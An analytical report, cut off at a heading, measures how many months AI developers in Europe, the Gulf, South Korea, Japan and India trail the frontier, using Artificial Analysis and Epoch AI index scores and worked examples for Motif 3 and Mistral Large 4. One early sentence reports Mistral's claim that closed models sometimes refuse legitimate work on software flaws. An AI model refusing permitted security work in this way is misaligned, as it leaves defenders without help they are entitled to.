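# How far AI developers in Europe, the Gulf, South Korea, Japan and India trail the frontier, and what it means for US–China rivalry

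## The developers being compared and the terms of the comparison

Most large general-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, come from the United States and China. The strongest are American, and Chinese models follow some months later. Companies and state institutes in Europe, the Gulf, South Korea, Japan and India trail both. When a French or Korean laboratory releases its strongest model, the basic questions are how long ago another developer first reached that level and who should care.

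How far these developers trail the frontier matters to buyers. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reported that the French company Mistral was pitching its newest model to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI, meaning models that customers can reach only through the developer's own service. Such a business may accept a lag of a few months in exchange for control, but probably not a lag of two years. Mistral makes its case most strongly to computer security teams, arguing that closed models sometimes refuse legitimate work on software flaws and that losing access during an attack would be dangerous. Governments that pay for national models can use the lag as a rough measure of what their money bought. People considering agreements between Washington and Beijing also need to know whether any other countries matter.

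### The frontier and the developers behind it

The frontier is the highest capability reached by any publicly released model at a given date, so it excludes models that laboratories have not released. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI development, combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one capability score. By that score, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. In data that run to December 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, but the gap ranged from four to 14 months, so a single figure for a country doesn't show how much its gap varies over time. The leading American developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot.

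In its database of models, Epoch AI also uses "frontier model" for any model that ranked among the top five by training computation when it was released. This second use of "frontier" can mislead, because a model trained with a huge amount of computation can still be mediocre.

Third-tier developers are those based outside the United States and China that train or adapt large general-purpose models. The main ones, by region:

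- In France, Mistral, a Paris company that publishes many of its models for download.
- In the United Arab Emirates, the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi that makes the Falcon models, and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence.
- In South Korea, LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the startup Upstage, which lead the three teams left in a state-backed contest to build a national model.
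- In Japan, Sakana AI, a Tokyo startup that has specialised in combining existing models, and Preferred Networks, which trains its own.
- In India, Sarvam AI of Bengaluru, which concentrates on Indian languages.

Officials in the Korean contest do not choose by benchmarks alone. In August 2026, the government dropped a fourth team, Motif Technologies, despite its strong showing on global benchmarks (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*).

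These developers' home countries are middle powers, states with enough money, talent or industry to matter in AI but far less than the United States or China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves less than a fifth for everybody else. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 50 notable American models for 2025, 30 Chinese, five South Korean and one French. Epoch AI's staff pick these models by hand, so the list is not exhaustive, and a count cannot show how far a country lags because one good model is enough to close a gap. On measured capability, the testing firm Artificial Analysis put South Korea in "a clear third place", the Korean newspaper Edaily reported in August 2026, some six weeks before Mistral released Large 4.

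### Training, weights and parameters

A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine what text it produces in response to the text it receives. Training sets these numbers in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns a broad range of language and facts from a very large general dataset, typically by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Post-training then refines the model, and may use worked examples of good answers or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to success.

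According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training, the techniques developers apply after a model's initial training, though more computation in the initial training still helps. Mistral, for example, opened a preview of Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and published the weights later that month, after three more weeks of reinforcement learning. Between the two versions, the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, rose from 28% (Mistral's own measurement) to 41%. Anyone who computes a lag for this model therefore has to say which version they mean.

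A developer releases open weights when it lets others download the trained parameters and run them on their own machines. Some licences allow any use, some attach conditions, and some permit only noncommercial work. The four Korean models from the summer of 2026 cover that range. *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지…'독파모 4강' 스펙 비교* (서, 2026), a comparison of their specifications, reported that LG and SK Telecom allow free commercial use, Upstage requires any derived model to carry its "Solar" name, and Motif requires written permission before anyone makes money from its model.

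Open weights also fall short of open source. Liesenfeld (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, criticised Mistral for publishing the weights of an earlier model, Large 3, while withholding the training data. Outsiders can run and modify such a model, but they cannot rebuild it or check what went into it. For a country worried about dependence, though, the weights matter most. Once someone has a copy, the supplier has no practical way to switch it off, although it can still decline to publish the weights of its next model.

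News reports usually give a model's size as its total parameters, but this number overstates how much most large open-weight models cost to run. These models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which the network contains many specialised parts and activates only a few for each token (a word or fragment of a word). Total parameters determine how much memory the model needs, while the cost of running it depends largely on its active parameters, the share used for each token.

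| Model | Developer | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | 1,000 | 49 | 4.9% |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG AI Research | 750 | 37 | 4.9% |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | 688 | 33 | 4.8% |
| Motif 3 Beta | Motif Technologies | 314 | 13 | 4.1% |
| Solar Open 2 | Upstage | 250 | 15 | 6.0% |

Neither column is a good guide to capability. LG's model is the largest of the four Korean models, but it scored well below Motif's, which is less than half its size, in the August ranking that Edaily reported.

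### Four degrees of dependence on foreign models

Two laboratories can get the same score even if one did far more of the work itself. The important difference is how much of its model each could keep using or reproduce if foreign suppliers stopped cooperating.

The most dependent arrangement is routing, where a developer builds a system that passes tasks to other firms' models and selects or combines their answers. Sakana AI published one such method in 2025. It divided attempts at a problem among OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's R1, and gave more attempts to whichever was doing better. A routing system can have a lag of roughly zero, or even run ahead of the frontier, because a good combination sometimes beats all its members. But its lag is almost no guide to what the developer could do alone. If the American suppliers closed the developer's accounts, the system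 would fall the same day to the level of the remaining open-weight models.

Adapting means taking another developer's open weights and continuing the training. In 2025, India's Sarvam AI built Sarvam-M on a small model from the French company Mistral, and the Mohamed bin Zayed University built K2 Think on Alibaba's Qwen. An adapted model's lag includes both the original model's lag at release and the time spent adapting it. Suppose a Chinese company publishes weights that match what the frontier had reached seven months earlier, and a laboratory elsewhere spends three months adapting them. If the adapted model scores no higher than the original, its lag is ten months. If the extra training lifts it to a level the frontier reached four months later, the lag drops to six months, which is shorter than the Chinese model's lag at release. In both cases, the lag depends mostly on how good the published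 weights were and how soon they appeared. The laboratory keeps its copy of the weights, but its next model depends on another developer's decision to publish again.

A laboratory that trains from scratch starts with random parameters instead of another developer's weights. Nearly all who do this outside the United States and China use imported chips. Mistral trained Large 4 this way on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres; Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, rounds the number to 4,000 and puts the training time at roughly two months. The Korean teams also rely on Nvidia, and 안 (2026), in *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획"(상보)*, reported that the government plans to give the three surviving teams more of its B200 chips. A lag at this level does measure the laboratory's own research, data and money,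 given the chips it can get. A halt to chip exports would not affect the finished model or stop the installed machines, but it would hurt the next generation of models and do more harm to the one after that.

However, "from scratch" refers only to a model's weights. A laboratory could start from random parameters, train its model on answers from a foreign one, and still accurately describe it as built from scratch. Stanford HAI describes growing evidence that AI-generated text works well in post-training. Outsiders often cannot confirm even the claim about weights. Epoch AI lists a base model for 709 of the 3,731 models in its data. The others may have had no base model, or nobody may have recorded one.

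Training from scratch on domestic chips is the most independent position, and it is rare outside the United States and China. Japan has a small example in Fugaku-LLM, a 13-billion-parameter model that a group of universities and companies released in 2024. They trained it on the Fugaku supercomputer, whose processors Fujitsu designed. Running a model on domestic chips is much easier than training one, and announcements can leave unclear which of the two a company has done. The Asia Business Daily's *Korean Models Stand Out in the Era of Sovereign AI*, from July 2025, describes how the Korean firm FuriosaAI used its own chip with LG's Exaone model, but only to run the finished model.

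"Domestic" also has to refer to where a chip is designed rather than where it is made, because hardly anyone could meet a stricter test. Stanford HAI notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, including Nvidia's. China has gone furthest towards a separate supply, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026.

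The lag of a model trained on domestic chips would show what a country could sustain under an embargo, and it will usually be the longest of the four. A government that moves its laboratories from adapting Chinese weights to training models on home-designed chips makes itself more secure, but its measured lag will probably grow. Lag figures are therefore comparable only between models with the same degree of dependence.

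### Which country a laboratory belongs to

Google DeepMind shows why the comparison needs a rule for assigning developers to countries. It started in London in 2010 and still has its headquarters there, but Google, an American company, bought it in 2014. Its researchers work in Britain, the United States and elsewhere, and it trains its models on Google's computers. Britain is at the frontier if DeepMind counts as British, and otherwise is a middle power with no frontier developer.

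Data collectors assign models to countries in different ways. Stanford HAI assigns a model to a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution based there, so one model can count for two countries. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2017* (2025) uses the location of the authors' primary organisation. Epoch AI records the country or countries of the developing organisation. It lists Google DeepMind's Gemini models under both the United States and the United Kingdom, and Mistral's models under France.

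The results do not always follow from the written rules. For 2025, Stanford HAI credits the United Kingdom with one notable model and Google, including DeepMind, with twelve. The United Kingdom apparently got no share of the credit for most of the Gemini models, though the stated rule seems to allow it one.

For a question about rivalry between states, it is most useful to assign a laboratory to the country where the organisation with the final say over its training and releases has its headquarters. That organisation can move the staff, withhold a model or shut a project, and its home government can put legal pressure on it to do so. By this test Google DeepMind is American, and a drawback is that a great deal of British talent is not counted as British. Mistral is French, and would remain so even with American shareholders and Nvidia chips, as long as none of those shareholders could overrule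 the management in Paris.

The location of a laboratory's data centres does not change its nationality, but it does affect how exposed it is to foreign governments. A French developer that rented all its computers from an American cloud company would still be French, but a dispute with Washington could stop its work within days. This is presumably why Mistral advertises a European service that it operates from end to end, under European law and without other digital providers. Some projects, such as a model built jointly by institutions in two countries, have no single controlling party. For these, it is sensible to compute the result with the model assigned to each country in turn and see whether it changes.

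### Why the lag matters politically

Two states may reject an agreement that would benefit both if each fears that the other will gain more and later use the advantage against it. In AI, the worry is that the United States and China will refuse to slow down or restrain themselves together, because any lead one gives up seems to go to the other. How well this reasoning holds depends partly on whether any third country is close enough behind to take the lead instead.

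## How to turn benchmark scores into a lag in months

Computing a lag requires a single scale that scores models from different countries and years. The two in wide use are Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and Epoch AI's combined score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI is better for long trends, while the Intelligence Index covers more developers outside the United States and China.

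### What the two indices measure

Artificial Analysis runs each model through the same tests under the same conditions, and its index is a weighted average of the results. Version 5.0.1, in use since November 2026, has nine tests.

| Test | What the model has to do | Tasks | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase 1.1 | Prepare documents for simulated business projects | 91 | 15% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Complete office workflows across several business apps | 657 | 5% |
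| GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 100 | 5% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Change the code of open-source projects | 132 | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work at a computer's command line | 66 | 10% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Carry out scientific work at the command line | 70 | 15% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve physics problems | 40 | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience 1.1 | Recall facts, and avoid guessing when it doesn't know | 3,000 | 15% |
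| HLE-Diamond | Answer difficult exam questions | 1,000 | 10% |

About 60% of the weight goes to tests in which the model uses software tools over many steps. A model that answers single questions well but does badly on long tasks will get a low score.

AA-Briefcase scores depend partly on the taste of AI judges. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compare submissions from two of the models being tested and pick the one with the better analysis or presentation. Artificial Analysis combines these choices with pass-or-fail checks into a rating like those used in chess. It then subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000, so a rating of 1,000 earns a quarter of the credit for this test, or 3.75 points on the index. Using judges from three companies limits favouritism towards any one of them, but all three companies are American. If American models tend to prefer the same kinds of documents, using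 several of them as judges will not correct for that.

Some of the tests are also small. If a model passes 40% of the 66 Terminal-Bench tasks, the standard error is about six percentage points, treating the tasks as a sample of all similar work. Terminal-Bench has a 10% weight, so that error is worth 0.6 points on the index, and several other tests are about as noisy. Scores also depend on the reasoning setting. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 55 at its highest setting when Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 4.1 in June, but 53 one setting lower, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026). A difference of a point or two is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

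For the ECI, models do not all have to take the same tests. Epoch AI collects scores on many benchmarks and fits a curve that gives each AI model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *d* and a slope *a*:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *d*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and more capable models should score closer to 100%. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) has 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) has 150.

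Epoch AI estimates the error in its index by randomly resampling the benchmark scores and refitting the index 500 times. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 162.5, with a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so an error of three points amounts to two and a half months. Scores also change as new results arrive. GPT-5.5 Pro had 159.4 points in Epoch AI's data from May 2026 and 161.7 in the data from September. The scores of two models should therefore be compared using the same edition of the data.

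The September data include models from Mistral and from the UAE's Technology Innovation Institute, but none from South Korea, Japan or India. For those countries the Intelligence Index is usually the only independent scale.

### Three measures of the same distance

A model's lag is the number of months between its release and that of the first publicly released model to score at least as high. The comparison uses the model's independently measured score and a single version of one index. The first model to reach a given score is the frontier on that day, because every other model still scores lower.

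Write *S* for the model's score, *D* for its release date, *F*(*D*) for the frontier's score on that date, *T*(*S*) for the date when the frontier first reached *S*, and *r* for the frontier's average improvement per month. Then:

- points gap = *F*(*D*) − *S*
- matching-date lag = *D* − *T*(*S*)
- trend lag = (*F*(*D*) − *S*) / *r*

The matching-date lag is the easiest to explain because it refers to a specific older model. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) computed it for the 23 open-weight models that beat every earlier open model on version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index. The measure's weakness is that the older model needs a score on the same version, and Artificial Analysis does not retest every model. When Raschka (2026) collected scores for a gallery of 110 models on 2 November 2026, only 15 had a total on version 5.0. With so few older models scored on the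 newest version, the apparent first match may just be the oldest model retested.

Calculating a trend lag requires only today's frontier score and a rate of improvement. But the result depends heavily on the period used to estimate that rate, and Intelligence Index points are not equally hard to gain at the top and bottom of the scale. Reporting the gap in points avoids both problems but does not give a lag in months.

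All these measures give a model's lag on its release day. The lag then grows by a month every month until the developer replaces the model, so the average lag over all days will usually be longer than the average over release days.

### Why Epoch AI's months and points disagree

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the frontier on average, with a gap of about seven ECI points. For January to May 2026, it found a lag of four months and a gap of eight points. The frontier gains 14 points a year, so seven points should take six months and eight points almost seven. The lag calculated from this trend is therefore nearly twice the published lag in both cases.

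Most of the difference in the 2026 figures comes from what counts as catching up. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date when the frontier model was not significantly better. It counted the open model as level if it beat the older frontier model in at least 5% of the resampled versions of the index, even if it lost in all the others. When Epoch AI required the open model's central score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

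Six months is close to the trend lag. The 90% interval on the points gap is seven to 11 points, or six to just over nine months, so the difference between six months and the trend lag is within the error. The four-month figure is better read as the shortest lag that the data do not rule out. For a buyer estimating when the frontier reached the same level, six months is the best guess.

The October 2025 analysis also counted statistical ties as matches, which shortened the lag. It treated DeepSeek-V2, with 125 points, as having matched GPT-4, with 126, because the difference was not statistically significant. The lag was shorter still because Epoch AI measured the time between the frontier line and the open-model line only at levels of capability that both had reached. The strongest open model with a score, a version of DeepSeek-R1, had about 140 points, while GPT-5 had 150. No open model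 had reached the top ten points, so those levels added nothing to the average lag in months, although they counted fully towards the average gap in points.

Converting at 14 points a year also understates the lag for this earlier period. The data began in January 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that the frontier advanced about six points a year until September 2024, when reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. At that pace, seven points would take 14 months. Epoch AI's interval for the October lag, 1.1 to 5.3 months, accounts for noise in the scores but not for these choices of definition.

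The rise from three months to four is poor evidence that open models fell further behind, because the two analyses cover periods of very different lengths and use different rules for what counts as a match.

### The US–China lag as a yardstick

Epoch AI used another rule to estimate China's average lag at seven months, with a range of four to 14. For each day, it took the best Chinese model and measured the time since the leading American model last scored the same or lower, treating scores within one ECI point as equal.

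The 14-month maximum is due in large part to GPT-4. OpenAI released it in March 2023, and it led the index for roughly a year, by Epoch AI's count, while no later model has led for much more than three months. Chinese developers did not match it until May 2024, when DeepSeek-V2 was only three points behind the best American model on the September 2026 scores. At six points a year, three points is a trend lag of six months, less than half the matching-date lag. A long plateau at the frontier lengthens the matching-date lag because more time passes after a model first reaches that level, even though the level to be matched does not rise.

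The September data give a more recent estimate. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out on 16 July 2026 and scored 157.3 points. The first American model at that level was GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 158.6 points on 5 March, so the matching-date lag was 4.4 months. When Kimi K3 came out, the frontier model was Claude Fable 5, which scored about five points higher. That gap also gives a trend lag of 4.4 months.

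That agreement makes the figure look more precise than it is. Kimi K3's 90% interval runs from 154.7 to 159.7 points. At the lower end, the first American model to score that high was GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, so the lag is seven months. At the upper end, it was GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, so the lag is under three months. The day before Kimi K3 came out, China's best model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, and the lag was about seven months. Kimi K3's release cut the lag by more than two and a half months, but four weeks later it was back above five months.

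For third-tier developers, a lag of about seven months would be typical by Chinese standards, and a lag of 14 months would equal China's longest in this period.

### A worked example: Motif 3

Motif 3 is the strongest Korean model on version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index, with a score of 47 (서, 2026, *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)*). Artificial Analysis dates the beta version to 14 July 2026, and Opper's *Motif 3*, a page that republishes the firm's scores, puts the full release 29 days later, on 12 August.

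The best candidate for the first American model at 47 is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, released on 17 February 2026. Sonnet 5 scored 53 on version 4.1, six points more than Sonnet 4.6, so Sonnet 4.6 scored 47. No earlier model seems to qualify, because Sonnet 4.6 is the first closed model to reach 44 in the data that yaroslavvb collected.

These scores come from version 4.1, whereas Motif's comes from 4.1.1. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported when it introduced 4.1.1 on 6 August that most models moved by less than a point and that the largest increase was 2.7 points. An earlier model would replace Sonnet 4.6 as the first match only if its score rose by at least two points. That is unlikely but possible, since Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 vs Claude Sonnet 5* lists Sonnet 5 at 55 on 4.1.1, two points higher than on 4.1.

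The frontier model on 12 August was Claude Opus 5, which came out on 24 July and scored 63 points. GPT-5.5, which came out on 23 April, scored 55. The frontier therefore gained eight points in just over three months, or about 2.65 a month.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Points gap | 63 − 47 | 16 points |
| Matching-date lag | 12 August − 17 February 2026 | 5.8 months |
| Trend lag | 16 ÷ 2.65 | 6.0 months |

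The two lags agree here mainly because the comparison uses a strict match and the frontier rose fairly steadily. Estimating the rate from Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 5 would have been circular, because dividing the gap by that rate gives the time between their releases. The rate used here mixes two versions of the index. If GPT-5.5 gained a point on version 4.1.1, the frontier rose by only 2.3 points a month and the trend lag is nearly seven months.

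The choice of matching model matters about as much. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before Sonnet 4.6, and Opus scored 53 on version 4.0 to Sonnet's 51, but perhaps nobody retested Opus on the newer version. If it would also have reached 47 on that version, the lag is 6.2 months. If instead Sonnet 4.6 fell just below 47 in the regrading, the next candidate is GPT-5.4, released on 5 March, and the lag is 5.3 months.

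Using different tests could change the lag further. Artificial Analysis (2026) found Sonnet 4.6 "essentially tied" on version 4.0 with GPT-5.2, which dates from December 2025. A model that matched Sonnet 4.6 on that version would lag by eight months if it came out on the same day as Motif 3. Version 4.1 gave more weight to long tasks with tools, which suited Sonnet 4.6 better. It is fair to say that Motif 3 lags by about six months on version 4.1.1, but giving the lag to two decimal places would be meaningless.

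Motif's six-month lag does not put it level with Chinese developers, even though China's average lag on the ECI is seven months. The two lags are measured on different scales, and the Chinese average includes the days between releases. DeepSeek released an updated V4 Pro one day after Motif 3, and it scored 53 on the same version of the Intelligence Index, according to figures that the programmer Willison (2026) quoted that month. That is six points more than Motif 3.

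### Errors and how to spot them

Mixing index versions produces the largest errors. labindex, a site that tracks model releases, listed Mistral Medium 3.5 at 39 when it came out in April 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* lists it at 5 on version 5.0.1, because Artificial Analysis had replaced the tests with harder ones. VentureBeat reported a similar change in January, when top scores fell from 73 to 50 or below with the arrival of version 4.0. Counting small revisions, the index went through nine versions between January and November 2026. When every developer's scores fall suddenly at once, the index has usually moved to a new version.

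No single factor converts scores from one version to another, because models' scores fall by different amounts. Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Opus 5 fell from 63 on version 4.1.1 to 51 on version 4.3, while DeepSeek's updated V4 Pro fell from 53 to 36. The gap between them widened from ten points to 15, though neither model had changed. The distortion is greatest for weak models, because the hard tests barely distinguish between them. When rescored on version 4.1, Upstage's Solar Mini appears to have been the best open model in early 2024, ahead of much larger ones such as Llama 2 70B. yaroslavvb excluded it, treating its rank as an artefact of scores near the bottom of the scale.

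Self-reported scores usually make a lag look shorter. A developer can choose how many attempts the model gets, which software surrounds it and which results to publish. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, generally counts only the first attempt and uses the same conditions for every model. The error is visible when a developer and an independent tester publish different scores for the same model on the same test. Often there is no independent score, and then the lag calculated from the developer's own score is roughly its best case. Artificial Analysis's figures also need checking because, as Raschka notes, some of the totals on its model pages are estimates used until the evaluation is finished.

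Tuning to a benchmark is harder to catch, since the scores are real. A developer can train a model on problems much like the public test questions, so that it does better on the test than on similar work elsewhere. Epoch AI points to evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see, and suggests tuning as a plausible cause. If tuning is the cause, Epoch's estimate of the lag for open models is too short. Most third-tier developers publish their weights, so the same suspicion applies to them.

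As a rough check, if Motif had trained narrowly for version 4.1.1, its score should have fallen unusually far when Artificial Analysis brought in new tests. Opper lists Motif 3 at 33.6, a drop of 28%, on what appears to be version 4.3.2, in which tests introduced since August make up 40% of the weight. Between versions 4.1.1 and 4.3, DeepSeek's V4 Pro lost 32% and Claude Opus 5 lost 19%. Motif's score fell more than the American model's but no more than DeepSeek's, so there is no sign that Motif tuned for the old tests more than its Chinese competitor did, though both may have done so to some extent.

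Motif's score also came from a commissioned test. South Korea's science ministry commissioned Artificial Analysis to test the models in its contest, 서 reported, and planned to convert the results into 25 of the contest's 100 points. American companies have similar arrangements. Artificial Analysis worked with Anthropic to test Sonnet 5 before its release. A commission need not distort the measurement if the tester applies its usual method. The greater risk is that developers who know which index will decide their funding will optimise for it. A ministry official told 서 that the judges would look for excessive optimisation towards particular tests. A client may also be able to keep a poor result private, so a score that appears in the client's announcement but not on the tester's site deserves little weight.

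Weak coverage of local languages can instead make a lag look too long. The Intelligence Index is mainly in English. Artificial Analysis measures other languages in a separate index, with about 400 multiple-choice questions in each of 16 languages. These include Korean, Japanese, Arabic and French, but only two Indian languages, Hindi and Bangla, so neither index captures an Indian laboratory's progress in Tamil or Telugu. Multiple-choice questions are also a poor test of whether a model can draft a contract or handle a phone call in a language. The error shows up when a model ranks much higher on tests written by local speakers than on the general index. In that case, a local buyer should not rely on the English figure, though the higher rank does not mean the model is closer to the frontier overall.

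Finally, American laboratories have better models than those they have released. Epoch AI gives unreleased models as a second reason why its estimate of the open-model lag may be too short. Its May 2026 data include a Google DeepMind mathematics system that is marked as unreleased and has no ECI score. If a laboratory holds a model back for three months, a foreign developer trails the best existing model by three months more than it trails the best public one. Outsiders usually learn of such a model only later, when the company releases it or publishes results from it.

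A released model can still be unavailable to users. Claude Fable 5 led version 4.1 in June 2026 with 60 points, but Artificial Analysis noted that it was unavailable at the time. The best model that anyone could use was Claude Opus 4.8, with 56 points. Counting only usable models would have reduced every other developer's gap by four points, or about a month and a half at that summer's pace.

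## Measuring Europe's lag

In practice, Europe's lag is Mistral's lag, because other European groups' general-purpose models are much smaller. When Mistral previewed Large 4 in October 2026, Downing (2026) reported in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* that it ranked as the best model from outside the United States and China.

Two years earlier, Mistral had been close to the frontier. Epoch AI's *Mistral Large 2* gives the July 2024 model 128 points on the ECI, two fewer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out a month earlier. At the frontier's pace then, two points equaled about four months of progress. But the 90% interval on Large 2's score runs from 122 to 131, so the true lag could have been anywhere from zero to well over a year. American laboratories then turned to reasoning models, and by the end of 2025 Mistral was probably more than a year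 behind.

### From Large 3 to Large 4

Mistral released Large 3 on 2 December 2025, having trained it from scratch on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. The Decoder's *Paris-based Mistral releases Large 3, a major new open-source AI model* lists 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active, and an Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. The model scored 23 on the Intelligence Index, according to a March 2026 post by Artificial Analysis that the cryptocurrency exchange OKX republished. The index was then on version 4.0. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* gives a score of 49 on that version for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released eight days before Large 3. The gap was therefore 26 points.

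Medium 3.5 followed on 29 April 2026 and, despite its name, became Mistral's new flagship. According to labindex, it was the company's first model to combine instruction following, reasoning and coding in one set of weights. It has 128 billion parameters, uses all of them for every token, and is released under a modified MIT licence. It scored 39, presumably still on version 4.0.

The frontier model that week, GPT-5.5, scored 55 on version 4.1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored four points lower on version 4.1 than on version 4.0. Assuming a similar difference for GPT-5.5, it would have scored roughly 59 on version 4.0, about 20 points ahead of Medium 3.5.

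Dating exactly when American models first matched these two models' scores would require version 4.0 scores for American models from 2024 and 2025. Opus 4.5 had passed 39 by 24 November 2025, so Medium 3.5 lagged by at least five months. The trend gives a better estimate. From Opus 4.5 to GPT-5.5, the frontier rose by about ten points in five months, or two a month, which puts Medium 3.5 about ten months behind and Large 3 about 13. Using only measured scores, from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 in February, the rate was 1.7 points a month, which gives lags of 12 and nearly 16 months.

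The preview of Mistral Large 4 scored 38 on version 4.3.2, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and one point below DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, according to 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026). Converting that score to the older version 4.1.1 gives a range of dates for when American models reached the same level. If an American model lost between 19% and 32% of its score from version 4.1.1 to 4.3, as Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro did, 38 points on the newer version correspond to between 47 and 56 on the older one. Sonnet 4.6 reached 47 on 17 February 2026, and GPT-5.5 came within a point of 56 on 23 April. On that assumption, the preview trailed by between five and a half and seven and a half months on 6 October.

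The trend implies a similar lag. The frontier rose from 51 points with Opus 5 in July to 65 with Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, or about four points a month. At that rate, the preview's 20-point gap behind Claude Opus 5.5 amounts to about five months. This calculation combines scores from versions 4.3 and 5, which would normally be a mistake but is tolerable here because Opus 5.5 scored 58 on both.

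| Model | Release | Total parameters (billions) | Licence | Score (version) | Frontier score | Points gap | Estimated lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large 3 | 2 December 2025 | 675 | Apache 2.0 | 23 (4.0) | 49 | 26 | 13–16 |
| Medium 3.5 | 29 April 2026 | 128 | Modified MIT | 39 (4.0) | about 59 | about 20 | 10–12 |
| Large 4 preview | 6 October 2026 | 1,050 | Weights not yet public | 38 (4.3.2) | 58 | 20 | 5–7.5 |
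| Large 4 | 29 October 2026 | 1,050 | Mistral's own | 26 (5.0.1) | 58 | 32 | about 8 |

The lag at release shrank by about half in under a year. This somewhat overstates Mistral's progress, because Large 3 did not reason before answering and was not Mistral's best model when it came out. Magistral Medium 1.2, a closed reasoning model that Mistral already offered, scored 27. Measured by that model, Mistral was 11 to 13 months behind in December 2025. Medium 3.5 barely reduced that lag, so nearly all the catching up came with Large 4.

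The lag at release also understates how far behind a company is when it replaces its flagship only every five months. On 5 October 2026, Mistral's best model was still Medium 3.5, and its lag had grown to at least 15 months. A customer who had used Mistral's newest model every day since April would have been about a year behind the frontier on average.

### The size and score of Large 4

Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters in total. For each token, it uses four of its 128 specialised parts, plus one that is always active. Mistral puts the number of active parameters at 49 billion, while Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, gives 52 billion. Both are right because, as Maier (2026) explains in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, the higher number includes the embedding and output layers, which turn tokens into numbers at the start and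 back into tokens at the end.

The released model scores 26 on version 5.0.1, one point more than the preview and the highest score of any open-weight model from outside China. *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), an article by AI agents on the French news site Le Fil IA, puts Meta's Muse Spark Open at 25, and a one-point difference is within the noise. Even so, the position is new for Mistral. On 30 April, the day after Medium 3.5 came out, Artificial Analysis (2026) named Google and Nvidia as the developers of the two best open models from outside China, and Chinese laboratories held the whole top ten.

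The best Chinese open models score 32 on version 5, six points more than Large 4. The time gap is harder to establish. Downing lists Moonshot among the companies whose open models beat the preview. If that model is Kimi K3, from 16 July, a Chinese laboratory had passed Large 4's level almost twelve weeks before Mistral first showed Large 4.

Closed models are much further ahead. Fable 5.2 scores 65 on Artificial Analysis's tests, two and a half times Large 4's score. Version 5 of the tests widened this gap. According to Le Fil IA, twelve open-weight models lost between 12 and 16 points, while Opus 5.5 lost none. Large 4 lost 13, about as many as its Chinese rivals.

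Le Fil IA also reports that 60% of the new version's tests are private or have secret answers. The drop may therefore be due to tuning to public benchmarks, or only to weaker models losing more on harder tests, and the scores are not enough to tell which. If tuning is the main cause, the eight-month estimate for Large 4 is more accurate than the estimate of five to seven and a half months for the preview.

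### How the lag depends on the task

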